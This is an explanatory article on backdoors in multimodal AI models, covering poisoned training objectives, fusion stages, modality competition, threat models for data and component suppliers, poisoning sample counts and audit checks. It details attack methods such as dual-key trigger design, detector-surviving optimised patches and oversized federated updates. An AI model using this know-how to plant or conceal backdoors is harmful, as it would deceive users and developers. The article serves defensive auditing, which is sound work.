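# Backdoors in multimodal AI systems: how fusion stages and modality weighting create them, and how to audit for them

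## How multimodal systems combine inputs and what a backdoor is

A multimodal AI system works with more than one type of input at once. Each type is called a modality. Examples include images, text, audio, video, laboratory results, and LiDAR, the laser measurements that self-driving cars use to judge distance. A visual question answering (VQA) model takes a photograph and a question about it and returns an answer. An audio-visual speech recogniser combines the sound of a voice with video of the speaker's lips, which makes it more accurate in a noisy room.

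A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a model and that stays hidden until a chosen signal, the trigger, appears in the input. Without the trigger the model performs normally, so ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal the backdoor. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the first backdoor poisoning attack to BadNets, a 2017 experiment by Gu and colleagues. They added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training pictures and relabelled those pictures as a class they had chosen. The classifier learned to link the patch with that class, and then put any picture with the patch into it.

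In models that write text, a backdoor can have subtler effects than a wrong label. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on models that read images and text, tests five effects: refusing to answer, adding the attacker's text to an otherwise normal answer, dropping safety constraints, swapping one concept for another, and describing every triggered image as if it were one image the attacker chose. In the TrojVLM attack, which *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes, the caption still fits the picture but contains a phrase fixed in advance, which a user could easily mistake for a quirk.

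### Two attacks that look similar

An adversarial example can cause the same misbehavior as a backdoor. NIST defines an adversarial example as a test input modified to make the model misbehave at deployment. The attacker exploits a weakness that arose in untampered training, without changing the model. Prompt injection also leaves the model unchanged. It exploits the way applications combine untrusted text with instructions from a more trusted party, so that, for example, a sentence in a retrieved document acts as a command.

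In a backdoor attack, the attacker changes the model, then activates the backdoor with a signal, called a trigger, when the model is in use. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data, though an attacker can also plant a backdoor through the model's parameters or the training code. Because a backdoor depends on a change to the model, an auditor can test a suspected trigger on a clean copy of the same model. A backdoor trigger should have no effect there, whereas an injected instruction will often still work. The test is not conclusive. NIST cites work by Khaddaj and colleagues showing that, without further assumptions about the attack, backdoors can't be distinguished from features that occur naturally in the data. They differ in how the association got into the model, and the finished model may hold no record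 of that.

### The poisoned training objective

Han, Wu and colleagues, in *Backdooring Multimodal Learning*, write a multimodal model as encoders followed by a prediction head. An encoder is a network that turns one modality into numerical features. With the joining step, or fusion, written out separately as $g$, a model with $K$ modalities is

$$F_\theta(x) = h\big(g(\varphi_1(x^{(1)}), \ldots, \varphi_K(x^{(K)}))\big)$$

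where $x^{(k)}$ is the input in modality $k$, $\varphi_k$ its encoder, $h$ the head that produces the answer, and $\theta$ all the adjustable parameters. Training looks for the $\theta$ that makes the average loss $\ell$, a measure of error, as small as possible. Poisoning adds a second term:

$$\min_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_c}\,\ell(F_\theta(x), y) \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(\hat{x},\hat{y})\sim D_b}\,\ell(F_\theta(\hat{x}), \hat{y})$$

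The first term is the average error on the clean samples $D_c$, and minimizing it keeps the model performing well on its intended task. The second is the average error on the altered samples $D_b$, in which $\hat{x}$ carries a trigger in one or more modalities and $\hat{y}$ is the output the attacker wants. Minimizing this term trains the backdoor into the model. The factor $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first.

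An attacker who controls training can choose $\lambda$ and even use a different loss for the triggered samples. When an attacker can only slip samples into the data, ordinary training averages the loss over all samples, so the poisoned ones count in proportion to their number, and at 1% poisoning the effective $\lambda$ is about 0.01. *BackdoorVLM* sets $\lambda = 1$ for this case, which, read literally, would give a handful of poisoned samples as much influence as the entire clean set. A weight of 0.01 can still be enough, because if the trigger hardly ever occurs in normal samples, learning it adds almost nothing to the first term, the loss on clean data.

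The poisoning rate is the share of training samples that the attacker has altered. Han and colleagues count a sample once, even if several of its modalities carry a trigger. By choosing carefully which samples to alter, they reached an attack success rate above 96% with only 22 of about 443,000 VQA samples altered, and above 93% with 23 of 45,839 speech samples. A reviewer who drew 1,000 of those VQA samples at random would have roughly a 5% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

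Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output. Some studies define success more strictly. For VQA, Han and colleagues count a success only if the model's answer matches none of the human annotators' answers, which excludes cases where the attacker's answer happens to be correct. ASR can also mislead when it is reported without the unpoisoned model's rate. In *BackdoorVLM*'s jailbreak test, which measures whether a model follows harmful requests, the unpoisoned LLaVA-1.5-7B (a widely used open vision-language model) scored 35.6% with no trigger present. After training on data poisoned with a patch trigger, it scored 32.3% with the trigger, so the 32.3% alone is not evidence that the backdoor worked.

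### Early, intermediate and late fusion

Early fusion joins raw or lightly processed inputs before they reach the main model. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), an evaluation of models for cancer analysis, gives the example of a classifier for an enlarged heart. Each table row combines measurements from an image with vital signs and laboratory values from intensive care, and a single decision-tree program, XGBoost, takes the whole row as input.

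In intermediate fusion, a separate encoder processes each modality, and the system then combines the resulting features. For example, TM-CTC, the speech recogniser that Han and colleagues attacked, places its audio and video encodings side by side and passes them through a stack of self-attention layers. In these layers, each position in the sequence can draw information from every other position.

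Late fusion processes each modality separately and combines only the resulting decisions. *Multimodal Machine Learning for Early Prediction of Metastasis* (2026), a study of Swedish cancer patients, trained separate classifiers and took a weighted average of their predictions. It also built early-fusion and intermediate-fusion versions. The early-fusion version left out the free text because it did not fit into a table, so the choice of fusion stage determined which inputs could influence the result. Hybrid systems use more than one fusion stage.

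Papers use the names for fusion stages inconsistently. *Large Multimodal Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) uses "early fusion" for joining features, while a theoretical paper discussed below uses "late fusion" for a network that adds features together before a single head. Because the label is only a hint, an auditor should ask the supplier whether the system joins inputs, features or decisions.

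Most current vision-language models share a layout that *BackdoorVLM* describes in three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into features. A connector, often just one or two small layers, maps those features into the space in which a language model represents words. The language model then processes the converted features, called visual tokens, along with the question's tokens and generates its answer one token at a time. Developers commonly adapt such a model by training the connector and language model while keeping the vision encoder frozen. Older designs connect the vision encoder to the language model differently. Flamingo feeds visual features into the language model through extra attention layers, and InstructBLIP first compresses them with a module that also takes the instruction as input.

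Other models have no separate encoders. The developer converts images and text into tokens, joins them into one sequence, and relies on a deep network and a very large number of paired examples to learn how the two correspond. *Early Intervention for VFM-based Multimodal Medical Image Classification* (2026) calls this "LLM-style early fusion". This design has no connector to inspect, and any layer may mix the modalities.

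### Explicit weights and learned reliance

"Weighting" means two things in this field. Explicit weights are numbers in the design that someone can look up. The Swedish study gave each classifier in its late-fusion average a weight proportional to its score on validation data. Such a weight limits what a trigger can do. Suppose an attacker controls a classifier with a weight of 0.2 and drives its output to 1.0, while the others, with a combined weight of 0.8, stay at 0.1. The weighted average is 0.28, so the attack fails if the cut-off is 0.5. Gates are a less predictable kind of explicit weight because they compute new values for each input, so a trigger could in principle shift the weights themselves.

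A network's design does not show how much it will learn to rely on each modality. When a network is trained on two sets of features placed side by side, it may come to depend almost entirely on one of them. This dependence is spread over all the network's parameters, so the only way to find it is to alter an input and watch the output. Han and colleagues report that VQA models rely mainly on the question. A modality's task weight is how much it contributes to normal performance, and its backdoor weight is how much a trigger in that modality contributes to activating a backdoor. The two weights can differ, as they did for audio and video in the speech recogniser.

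### Why joint training neglects some inputs

Researchers had noticed that a network trained on several modalities together sometimes did worse than the best network trained on one, even though adding a modality should add information. *Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) gives a proof of how this can happen in a simplified setting. The network has a one-layer encoder for each of two modalities, and it adds the two sets of features and passes the sum to a linear head. Each class has a characteristic feature in each modality, but in a small fraction of samples, $\mu_r$ for modality $r$, that feature is too faint for modality $r$ alone to identify the class.

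The argument follows a quantity $\Gamma$, which measures how closely the best-matching neuron of an encoder lines up with the feature it ought to learn. Training begins from random values, so by chance one modality is slightly ahead for any given class. Early in training $\Gamma$ grows approximately as

$$\Gamma_{t+1} \approx \Gamma_t + \eta A\, \Gamma_t^{\,q-1}, \qquad q \ge 3$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $A$ is roughly constant and $q$ comes from the shape of the activation function. Growth depends on at least the square of the current value, so a small lead compounds. Take $q = 3$, equal $A$, and starting values of 0.010 and 0.012. In the continuous version of the equation, by the time the leader reaches 1 the other has reached only about 0.057, and a lead of 20% has become a factor of nearly 18.

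After that, the encoder that is ahead fits the training data well enough for the loss to fall, which leaves little training signal for the other encoder. The network ends with zero training error even though one encoder has learned almost nothing about that class. The network usually learns the modality with the stronger signal, but Huang and colleagues show that there is always some chance it learns the weaker one instead.

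They also derive that if modality $r$ prevails with probability $p_r$, the joint model's error on new data is close to $p_1\mu_1 + p_2\mu_2$, where $\mu_r$ is the error of modality $r$ alone. With invented figures of $\mu_1 = 2\%$, $\mu_2 = 6\%$ and $p_1 = 0.7$, the joint error is about 3.2%, which is worse than using the first modality by itself. Their experiment on classifying items from images and text fits the theory. After joint training, the image encoder on its own had zero accuracy on classes such as "fabric" and "business", which an image-only network had classified with some success.

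The proof covers shallow encoders that start from random values. Large vision-language models start from encoders that have already had long separate training, which Huang and colleagues expect to reduce the problem. The proof therefore doesn't extend to those models, but the theory can guide what to look for. A trigger is still one more feature for the network to learn, and if the trigger has parts in two modalities, the network can learn to produce the same output from either part.

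*When One Modality Rules Them All* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes the main training methods for restoring the balance between modalities. Peng and colleagues (2022) adjust the gradients, the signals that update the parameters, during training so that no modality learns much faster than the others. Wei and Hu (2024) add a separate loss for each modality and look for updates that avoid conflict between these losses and the joint one. Fan and colleagues (2023) help slow-learning modalities learn faster, and Ma and colleagues (2025) rearrange the data so that each modality trains on the samples that are hard for it. All these methods are designed to improve ordinary performance. A model that relies more on a previously neglected input may also respond better to a trigger there, so an auditor should not count balancing as a defence without testing it.

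### One triggered pair on its way through a model

A user might give a LLaVA-type model a photograph of a woman with a bag and ask, "What is she holding?" The model has a backdoor that responds to a mark in the image. The system first resizes the photograph and may also crop it. Resizing can blur away a fine pattern, and cropping can remove a mark near the edge.

What remains goes into the vision encoder. A failed attack does not prove that the encoder discarded the trigger. In *BackdoorVLM*, with about 1% of the data poisoned and the encoder frozen, a patch trigger never made LLaVA refuse to answer (ASR 0.0%), while a pattern blended over the whole picture did so 97.3% of the time. At 5% poisoning, the same type of patch reached 99.3%, with the encoder still frozen. Very probably, the encoder was passing on the patch's signal at the lower rate too, but the later parts of the model had not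 learned to use it.

The connector then converts the features into visual tokens. The middle layers of the language model combine these with the words of the question, and the signal can grow there. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, measured how much attention the model gave to visual tokens relative to the words of the prompt. Normally the words receive far more, but on triggered inputs attention shifted towards the image. For patch triggers, the extra attention fell on the tokens covering the patch. When the researchers spread the attention evenly over all visual tokens, the backdoor stopped working even though the trigger was still intact in the image. They had poisoned half of their 3,000 fine-tuning pairs, which is an extreme rate, and a backdoor from a lightly poisoned dataset may shift attention less.

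A trigger in the question takes a shorter route than one in the image because text reaches the language model without passing through a vision encoder or connector. This difference matters for a joint trigger (the "dual-key" design from VQA research), which is supposed to fire only when both its image part and its text part are present. When *BackdoorVLM* trained LLaVA on two-part triggers for the refusal task, the text part alone worked every time and the image part alone never did. The attacker might believe this backdoor needed both parts, and an auditor who tested only the image part would miss it.

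An audit therefore has to determine where a trigger could enter the system and which inputs, alone or together, could activate it.

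## Drawing the system map and setting the threat model

A system map lists everything that shaped a model's parameters and who supplied each item. A threat model lists the people the auditor will treat as possible attackers and what each could change. The map comes first because an auditor who overlooks a component also overlooks its supplier.

A hypothetical company offers an assistant that answers typed questions about photographs and sound recordings. The company took a public encoder that handles both images and audio, bought a connector from a small supplier, and attached them to a public language model. A contractor then tuned the assistant on 200,000 items scraped from about 4,000 websites. Each item pairs a picture or a recording with text.

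### Listing the components

The company's map might look like this:

| Component | Supplier | Data behind it | In the final tuning | Inputs that pass through it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-and-audio encoder | Research lab, public release | Web pictures and sound clips, sources unpublished | Frozen | Images, audio |
| Connector | Small company | Unknown | Trained | Images, audio |
| Language model, whose layers also do the fusion | AI developer, public release | Web text, sources unpublished | Frozen | Images, audio, text |
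| Adapter on the language model | Tuning contractor | The scraped items | Trained | Images, audio, text |
| Scraped items | About 4,000 websites, through the contractor | – | Training data | Images, audio, text |

Fusion shares a row with the language model because this design has no separate fusion module. A system with a separate fusion module needs a row for it. Auditors can enter "unknown" where they lack information, then ask the supplier about those entries.

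An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while the original model stays fixed. It needs its own row because it can hold a complete backdoor. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a researcher at the security company AISLE fine-tuned a backdoor into five open-weight language models, using one LoRA adapter (a common type) for each. When asked to change a file in the Linux kernel, the models included the malicious code in every output. They behaved normally on every other task the researcher tried.

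The "frozen" or "trained" entry determines which suppliers matter for a component. A frozen component can't acquire a backdoor from the tuning data, but it keeps any backdoor it already had. Further training may weaken an old backdoor or add a new one. Freezing one component does little to protect the others. *Meta-Research on Backdoors* (2026), a review of 16 papers that has not yet passed peer review, cites the VL-Trojan attack, which used poisoned pairs of images and instructions to plant a backdoor while the vision encoder stayed frozen.

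An auditor can check whether the encoder was in fact frozen. If the contractor did not change it, its weights in the finished assistant are identical to those in the lab's release. The usual method is to compare hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

Sources disagree about how much a matching hash proves. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), from a code-security company, argues that nobody can reliably detect tampering in a model, even with access to its weights. A backdoor could come from the training data or from a malicious version that someone hosts online. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* replies that a malicious version has a new hash, so it can't affect users who accept only the original file. It adds that the provider of a hosted model can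 replace the weights without customers knowing.

The map should note that a matching hash rules out a swapped file but doesn't show whether the original developer trained on poisoned data. For a component that the company reaches only over the internet, the map should also record that no one outside the provider can check which weights are running.

The map should also go back at least one generation, to the models used in training each component. Semgrep cites Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture about a compiler that secretly added a backdoor to every program it compiled, including later versions of itself, while its source code looked clean. The connector poses a similar problem because its supplier trained it to work with an encoder and a language model, and the company may never have examined the copies used.

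Finally, the map should list what the assistant can do besides answer. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), which studies coding agents, describes how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can lead to remote code execution, where an attacker runs commands on someone else's machine. A backdoor in the company's assistant can mislead a user even if the assistant only writes answers, but it could do much more damage if the assistant can also run commands or send messages.

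### What each attacker can change

A backdoor also needs someone or something to deliver its trigger. A user of the assistant can submit any picture, recording or question. An outsider can put a mark in a product photograph and wait for a customer to upload it. The attacker did not have to deliver the trigger for AISLE's backdoor, because ordinary users would eventually ask for a change to the kernel. A threat model should therefore record access at inference, when the finished model is in use, separately from access during training.

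Han and colleagues consider two kinds of malicious data supplier. One supplies the entire training set and can alter any sample. The other is one of several platforms whose data the developer merges, so it can alter only its own portion and must choose which samples to poison without seeing the rest. Either attacker may know the model's design and training settings, or only the task. Knowing only the task is more realistic, and an attacker in that position can train stand-in models to work out which samples matter.

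In the company's case, anyone who publishes a page that the contractor scrapes is a small data supplier. On average, each of the 4,000 sites supplies 50 items, or 0.025% of the set. Han and colleagues' attack on visual question answering altered fewer samples than that, but they selected those samples using a method that a site owner could apply only to its own pages.

The backdoor that the data supplier can plant during training depends on which parts of an item it controls. A site that supplies both pictures and captions can pair a marked picture with the answer it wants. A photo library whose captions come from elsewhere can't write that answer, so it would have to find pictures whose accurate captions already suit its purpose. To trigger the backdoor at inference, the supplier needs access to whichever modality carries the trigger. If the trigger is split between the image and the question,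 an outsider who can only plant images also needs the user to type the right words, which is more likely if those words are common.

**Component suppliers.** The supplier of an encoder or connector controls its parameters, can train it with any loss, and doesn't need access to the company's data. At inference, the trigger must arrive in an input that passes through the component, which for the company's encoder and connector means a picture or a recording. An attack is possible even if the supplier doesn't know which language model a customer will attach, and researchers have planted a backdoor through the connector alone.

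A **supplier of a whole model** controls every parameter and can design the parts of a joint trigger to work together. Any modality can activate the backdoor, alone or in combination. The customer also has no independently supplied parts to compare, so this attacker is the hardest to rule out.

A **fine-tuning contractor** chooses the tuning data and the loss, runs the training code and delivers the adapter. Because the adapter sits where all the inputs meet, the trigger could again be in any modality. To activate the backdoor, the contractor would usually need either user access to the finished assistant or a trigger that ordinary users produce on their own.

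**Participants in federated training.** In federated training, several organizations train one model without pooling their data. Each trains a copy on its own records and sends a coordinator the resulting change in the parameters, $\Delta_i$. With $n$ participants of equal weight, the coordinator computes

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Delta_i$$

With ten participants, each honest update counts for a tenth of the average. A malicious participant can make up for this by sending an update ten times as large, unless the coordinator limits the size of updates. The coordinator never sees the training data, so it can't look for altered samples. A hospital that trains only on X-rays could plant an image trigger that would work in every other hospital's copy of the model if someone submitted a marked X-ray.

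The auditor's access also belongs in the threat model. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, an experiment in recovering trigger phrases, assumes the defender has the weights and knows the attacker's aim, but doesn't have the training data. An outside auditor will often have the same access, but usually has to guess the attacker's aim.

### The company's assistant, stage by stage

The table below adds the attackers to the system map. Its last two rows would apply only if the company had bought the assistant ready-made or trained it with partners.

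| Stage | Attacker | Entry point | Activating modality | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | The lab, or someone hosting an altered copy | Encoder weights | Image or audio | Compare the hash with the original release, then test the encoder alone |
| Connector | The small company | Connector weights | Image or audio | Train a replacement on trusted data and compare answers |
| Language model before tuning | Its developer, or authors of web text in its training set | Weights or training text | Mainly text | Test the language model alone with typed input |
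| Tuning data | Website owners, or the contractor's staff | Scraped items | Any modality in the altered items, alone or jointly | Record the source of every item, and retrain without suspect sources |
| Tuning run, including fusion | The contractor | Adapter, connector or training code | Any, alone or jointly | Remove the adapter, restore the original connector and repeat the same inputs |
| Finished assistant | Supplier of the whole model | Any parameter | Any, alone or jointly | Search for triggers in every combination of inputs |
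| Federated round | A partner | Its parameter update | Usually a modality in the partner's data | Limit the size of updates, and test the model before and after each round |

Several of these checks only help once the auditor has a suspected trigger, because they compare its effect before and after a component is changed. Suppose a certain sound makes the assistant give a false answer. If the effect disappears when the auditor removes the adapter and restores the original connector, the tuning run or its data probably introduced it. If the effect persists, the auditor can try a replacement connector next.

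*Meta-Research on Backdoors* lists DECREE, which detects backdoors in encoders before deployment but does not remove them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents research towards a scanner for language models with open weights. A clean result from either would cover one row of the table, since neither tests how the company joined the parts.

The entry is "mainly text" because the developer of the language model did not know which connector the company would attach, so a typed phrase was the easiest trigger to plan. But if the assistant transcribes speech, someone could speak the phrase, and if it reads writing in photographs, the phrase could appear on a sign. A trigger based on meaning, such as a mention of a particular brand, might also work through a picture of the product. The auditor should try a suspected phrase through every input that can carry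 it.

The scraped data and the connector deserve attention first. Thousands of strangers could have altered the data at little cost, and the connector has few other users who might notice a problem. The public language model has many users, and Semgrep says there is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. That is weak reassurance, because Semgrep also says nobody has a reliable way to find such poisoning.

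### How many samples an attacker needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) challenged the assumption that an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data. Researchers used to describe poisoning this way, which made large models look safer because a fixed percentage of a huge dataset is a lot of material. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

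The team measured gibberish by perplexity, which for a text of $n$ tokens is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\ldots,w_{i-1})\Big)$$

where $p$ is the probability of each token given the ones before it. A perplexity of 50 means that the text is about as unpredictable as a random choice among 50 equally likely tokens at each step. The team counted an increase of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100 documents the attack did not work reliably on any model.

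The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The effective weight $\lambda$ of the poisoned samples therefore fell by a factor of about 22, and the attack still worked. Souly and colleagues suggest that, for the attack to work, a model has to take a certain number of training steps on poisoned samples, however much clean data comes in between. An auditor should therefore ask how many samples a supplier could have altered, as well as what share of the data they represent.

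The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to the company's situation. They tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned samples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples hardly changed the backdoor's success rate. They got the same result with GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Phrases that resembled the trigger rarely set off the backdoor, so an auditor who tests similar phrases may not find it.

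The study does not establish whether such backdoors last. In a separate experiment, the team trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued training it on clean data. The backdoor's success rate fell slowly, and how slowly depended on how the team had mixed in the poisoned data. They did not test whether a backdoor from initial training survives the realistic safety training that a commercial model receives. Semgrep cites the study as evidence that poisoning during initial training produces persistent behaviour, a stronger claim than the experiments support. Anthropic writes in its own account of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

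Attackers may find it harder to get poisoned documents into the training set than to write them. Anthropic argues that access, more than the number of documents, was already the main limit on attackers. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues (2023) that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a large public training set. They also note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, though few researchers have studied how feasible that is.

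A fine-tuner has no such access problem. In July 2026 Digital Trends reported an experiment by Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for Semgrep. She first fine-tuned an open-weight model to swap JavaScript coding conventions even when it was told not to. She then used ten poisoned examples to make it write code vulnerable to remote code execution. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100. She found larger models easier to compromise, and Souly and colleagues cite a similar finding by Bowen and colleagues (2024).

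Paxton-Fear's result is less well documented than the 250-document study. Dir.bg's *Отравянето на отворени AI модели струва под 100 долара*, a Bulgarian news report, quotes her social media announcement that she had made a real backdoor. Neither news report gives a success rate or names a trigger. If the model wrote vulnerable code on every request, it was a sabotaged model, and an ordinary code review would have a good chance of exposing it. AISLE's experiment is better evidence that a fine-tuner can cheaply add a hidden behaviour, because its models misbehaved only under one condition.

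Both the 250-document study and Paxton-Fear's experiment concern text models. Their results apply most directly to the company's language model and to triggers in typed questions. Neither 250 nor ten is a safe threshold for the scraped pictures and recordings, for several reasons:

- **Triggers have to survive conversion.** Resizing or resampling, the encoder and the connector may each weaken a trigger in a picture or sound, and a typed trigger skips all of them.
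- **The type of trigger matters as well as the count.** At the same low poisoning rate in *BackdoorVLM*, a blended pattern worked and a patch failed.
- **Inputs can compete.** Han and colleagues found that poisoning both audio and video could work less well than poisoning one of them. A text-only experiment can't show this effect, and it can't show how many samples a joint trigger needs.
- **The training differs.** Souly and colleagues trained whole models from scratch or tuned language models. The company trained a connector and an adapter between frozen parts.

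The true number for the company's assistant could be higher or lower. Han and colleagues' attack needed very few samples, but only because the attacker selected them carefully. Nobody has repeated the 250-document study on multimodal models of different sizes, so it is still unknown whether a near-constant number is enough for them.

### What the NIST and MITRE taxonomies contribute

An auditor also needs attack names that readers outside the project will recognize. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) supplies the most widely accepted ones. As the OECD summarizes it, the taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's goal (harming a system's availability, integrity or privacy), capabilities and access, and knowledge of the learning process. For generative AI, it adds supply chain attacks and the security of agents. It also covers poisoned updates in federated learning, according to Data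 Leverage References' *Adversarial Machine Learning*. Lead author Apostol Vassilev has presented the new index as a way to refer precisely to individual attacks and mitigations, which helps in an audit report.

These headings do not distinguish fusion stages. In NIST's terms, a poisoned connector and a poisoned language model from outside suppliers are both supply chain attacks on integrity, even though different inputs activate them and they require different checks. CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits* reports that NIST's work touches on attacks that combine image, text and audio, but describes them as an emerging threat.

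MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, run by the US non-profit MITRE. It groups attack techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's goals at each step of an intrusion, such as gaining initial access. ATLAS also collects case studies. Ratna Security, in an article on signing models, cites one about malicious models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. This case helps an auditor argue that an altered download is a realistic way in. Because ATLAS is arranged by the attacker's actions, it too has no division by early, intermediate or late fusion.

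Ratna Security's other references include reports of malicious code in Pickle model files, which can run commands when someone loads the file. An antivirus-style scan can find such code but would miss a learned backdoor, which is spread through ordinary numerical weights. The company should run the scan but not list it in the table as a backdoor check.

The auditor can combine these systems by giving each row of the stage table a NIST category and, where one fits, an ATLAS technique. The table still needs separate columns for the fusion stage and the activating modality.

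### Why published results are hard to compare

*Meta-Research on Backdoors* explains why an auditor will find it difficult to fill the last column of the table with defences that worked in published tests. Of the 16 papers it reviewed, 14 used custom or privately built datasets that did not overlap. Only four explicitly justified their assumptions about the attacker, and fewer than a fifth tested robustness outside their main threat model. The sample is small, but the studies discussed so far vary just as much. Han and colleagues altered a handful of chosen samples, while Zhang and colleagues poisoned half of their fine-tuning data. A defence that stops one of these attacks may have no effect on the other.

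Definitions of "backdoor" vary. *Meta-Research on Backdoors* includes attacks that need no poisoned data and leave the parameters unchanged, in which the attacker only manipulates inputs while the model is in use. These attacks are closer to adversarial examples under NIST's definitions. Inspecting training data or weights can't detect them, so a defence that relies on such inspection can look weak in a comparison simply because it was tested against attacks it was never meant to stop.

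The review's main case is BadCLIP, an attack on CLIP, which places images and captions in a shared embedding space. The attack reached success rates above 99% with less than 1% of the data poisoned. One defence, RVPT, reportedly cut the success rate from 99.83% to 2.76%, but other studies found defences less effective. The review attributes these differences to variation in datasets, prompt templates and measurement methods. It claims that most of the reported improvement disappears when researchers use identical data splits and prompts, but gives no figures. An auditor should therefore treat the claim as a reason to rerun a defence before relying on it, not as proof that RVPT fails.

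Before the company adopts a published defence, its auditor can enter the threat model it was tested against in the columns of the stage table. For RVPT, the entry would be a CLIP model with poisoned image–caption pairs and a trigger in the image. That resembles the row for the company's encoder, although that encoder also handles sound. The RVPT study provides very little evidence about the contractor's adapter or a trigger in a typed question, which would need separate tests.

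## Checking what preprocessing and alignment do to a trigger

Every input goes through several steps before a multimodal system combines it with the others. The system may shrink a photograph, run an object detector over it, or convert a recording to a lower sampling rate. A system with two sensors also has to align their inputs by matching parts of one to the corresponding parts of the other. These steps discard information that the designers thought the task didn't need, and they can remove a trigger in the process.

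For a backdoor to work, the trigger has to survive preprocessing and alignment both during training, so that the model can link it to the attacker's output, and when the model is in use. Let $T$ denote all the steps before fusion. If $T(\hat{x}) = T(x)$, the triggered input $\hat{x}$ and the clean input $x$ are identical after these steps, so no later part of the system can distinguish them. More often, the steps weaken or alter the trigger. The backdoor then works only on some inputs, or comes to depend on an intact trigger in another modality.

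Preprocessing can therefore protect a system by accident. But an attacker who knows about a preprocessing step can design a trigger to survive it, so an auditor needs to know how well the step blocks both triggers designed to survive it and triggers that were not.

### A frozen object detector in a VQA system

In many visual question answering (VQA) systems, a pretrained object detector first finds objects in the image, and the VQA model receives only the features of the highest-scoring ones. Developers usually keep the detector frozen while they train the VQA model. If the detector reports no object where a trigger patch is, or a different object each time, the VQA model has little from which to learn the trigger.

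Walmer, Sikka and colleagues (2021), in *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering*, tried to plant a joint trigger in such a system. In their threat model, the attacker trains the VQA model, but the detector comes from a trusted source and stays fixed. The trigger was a small square patch in the centre of the picture plus the word "consider" at the start of the question. The model was meant to answer "wallet" when both were present. They poisoned 1% of the training data and trained eight models for each patch, starting from different random values.

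They compared three styles of patch. Solid patches had a single colour. Crop patches were cut from photographs of real objects, such as a gold clock. For optimised patches, they searched for a pattern that makes the detector report the same object in any picture.

| Patch | ASR with both triggers | Image-only ASR | Question-only ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid (average of 5) | 74.4% | 0.03% | 29.1% |
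| Crop (average of 5) | 68.7% | 0.01% | 38.8% |
| Optimised (average of 5) | 91.6% | 0.10% | 7.4% |
| Best optimised patch | 98.3% | 0.22% | 1.1% |

Image-only and question-only ASR are the attack success rates when only the image trigger or only the question trigger is present. Both should be near zero if the backdoor truly requires both triggers. With solid patches, the trigger word alone produced "wallet" on almost 30% of questions, so an auditor who tried unusual opening words could find the backdoor without changing the image. This approach would rarely work against the best optimised patch.

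The crop patches did worst even though they showed real objects. Walmer and colleagues found that solid and crop patches produced either no new detections or inconsistent ones. For instance, the detector sometimes labelled a magenta patch as a lit screen. Optimised patches often produced several detections with the same label.

Accuracy on clean questions barely changed, at about 60.7% for the poisoned models and 60.75% for the unpoisoned ones.

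### Why the attacker trains on single triggers

The obvious way to plant a joint trigger is to add both parts to some samples and change the answer. When Walmer and colleagues did only this, the solid patch and the word together worked 100% of the time, but so did the word alone. Even with the best optimised patch, the word alone worked 98.2% of the time, so they had built an ordinary text backdoor. The word is a perfectly clear signal and crowds out the patch, much as the stronger modality usually crowds out the weaker one in Huang and colleagues' theory. The same thing happened to *BackdoorVLM*'s two-part triggers.

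To prevent this, Walmer and colleagues split the poisoned samples into three equal groups. The first had both triggers and the attacker's answer. The second had only the patch, the third had only the word, and both kept the correct answer. A model that answers "wallet" whenever "consider" appears now gets the word-only group wrong.

Suppose the patch doesn't survive the detector at all. The word-only samples and the samples with both triggers then look alike to the VQA model, and there are equal numbers of each. If the model gives "wallet" a probability $p$ whenever it meets the word, and the correct answer the rest, its average loss on these two groups is

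$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log p \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-p)$$

which is smallest at $p = 1/2$. The model can do no better than toss a coin, and the word works equally often with and without the patch. Only by using the patch can training bring the loss down further. So for an attack trained this way, the gap between the joint ASR and the question-only ASR gives a rough idea of how well the patch survives. In the table, the gap is 30 points for crops, 45 for solid patches and 97 for the best optimised patch.

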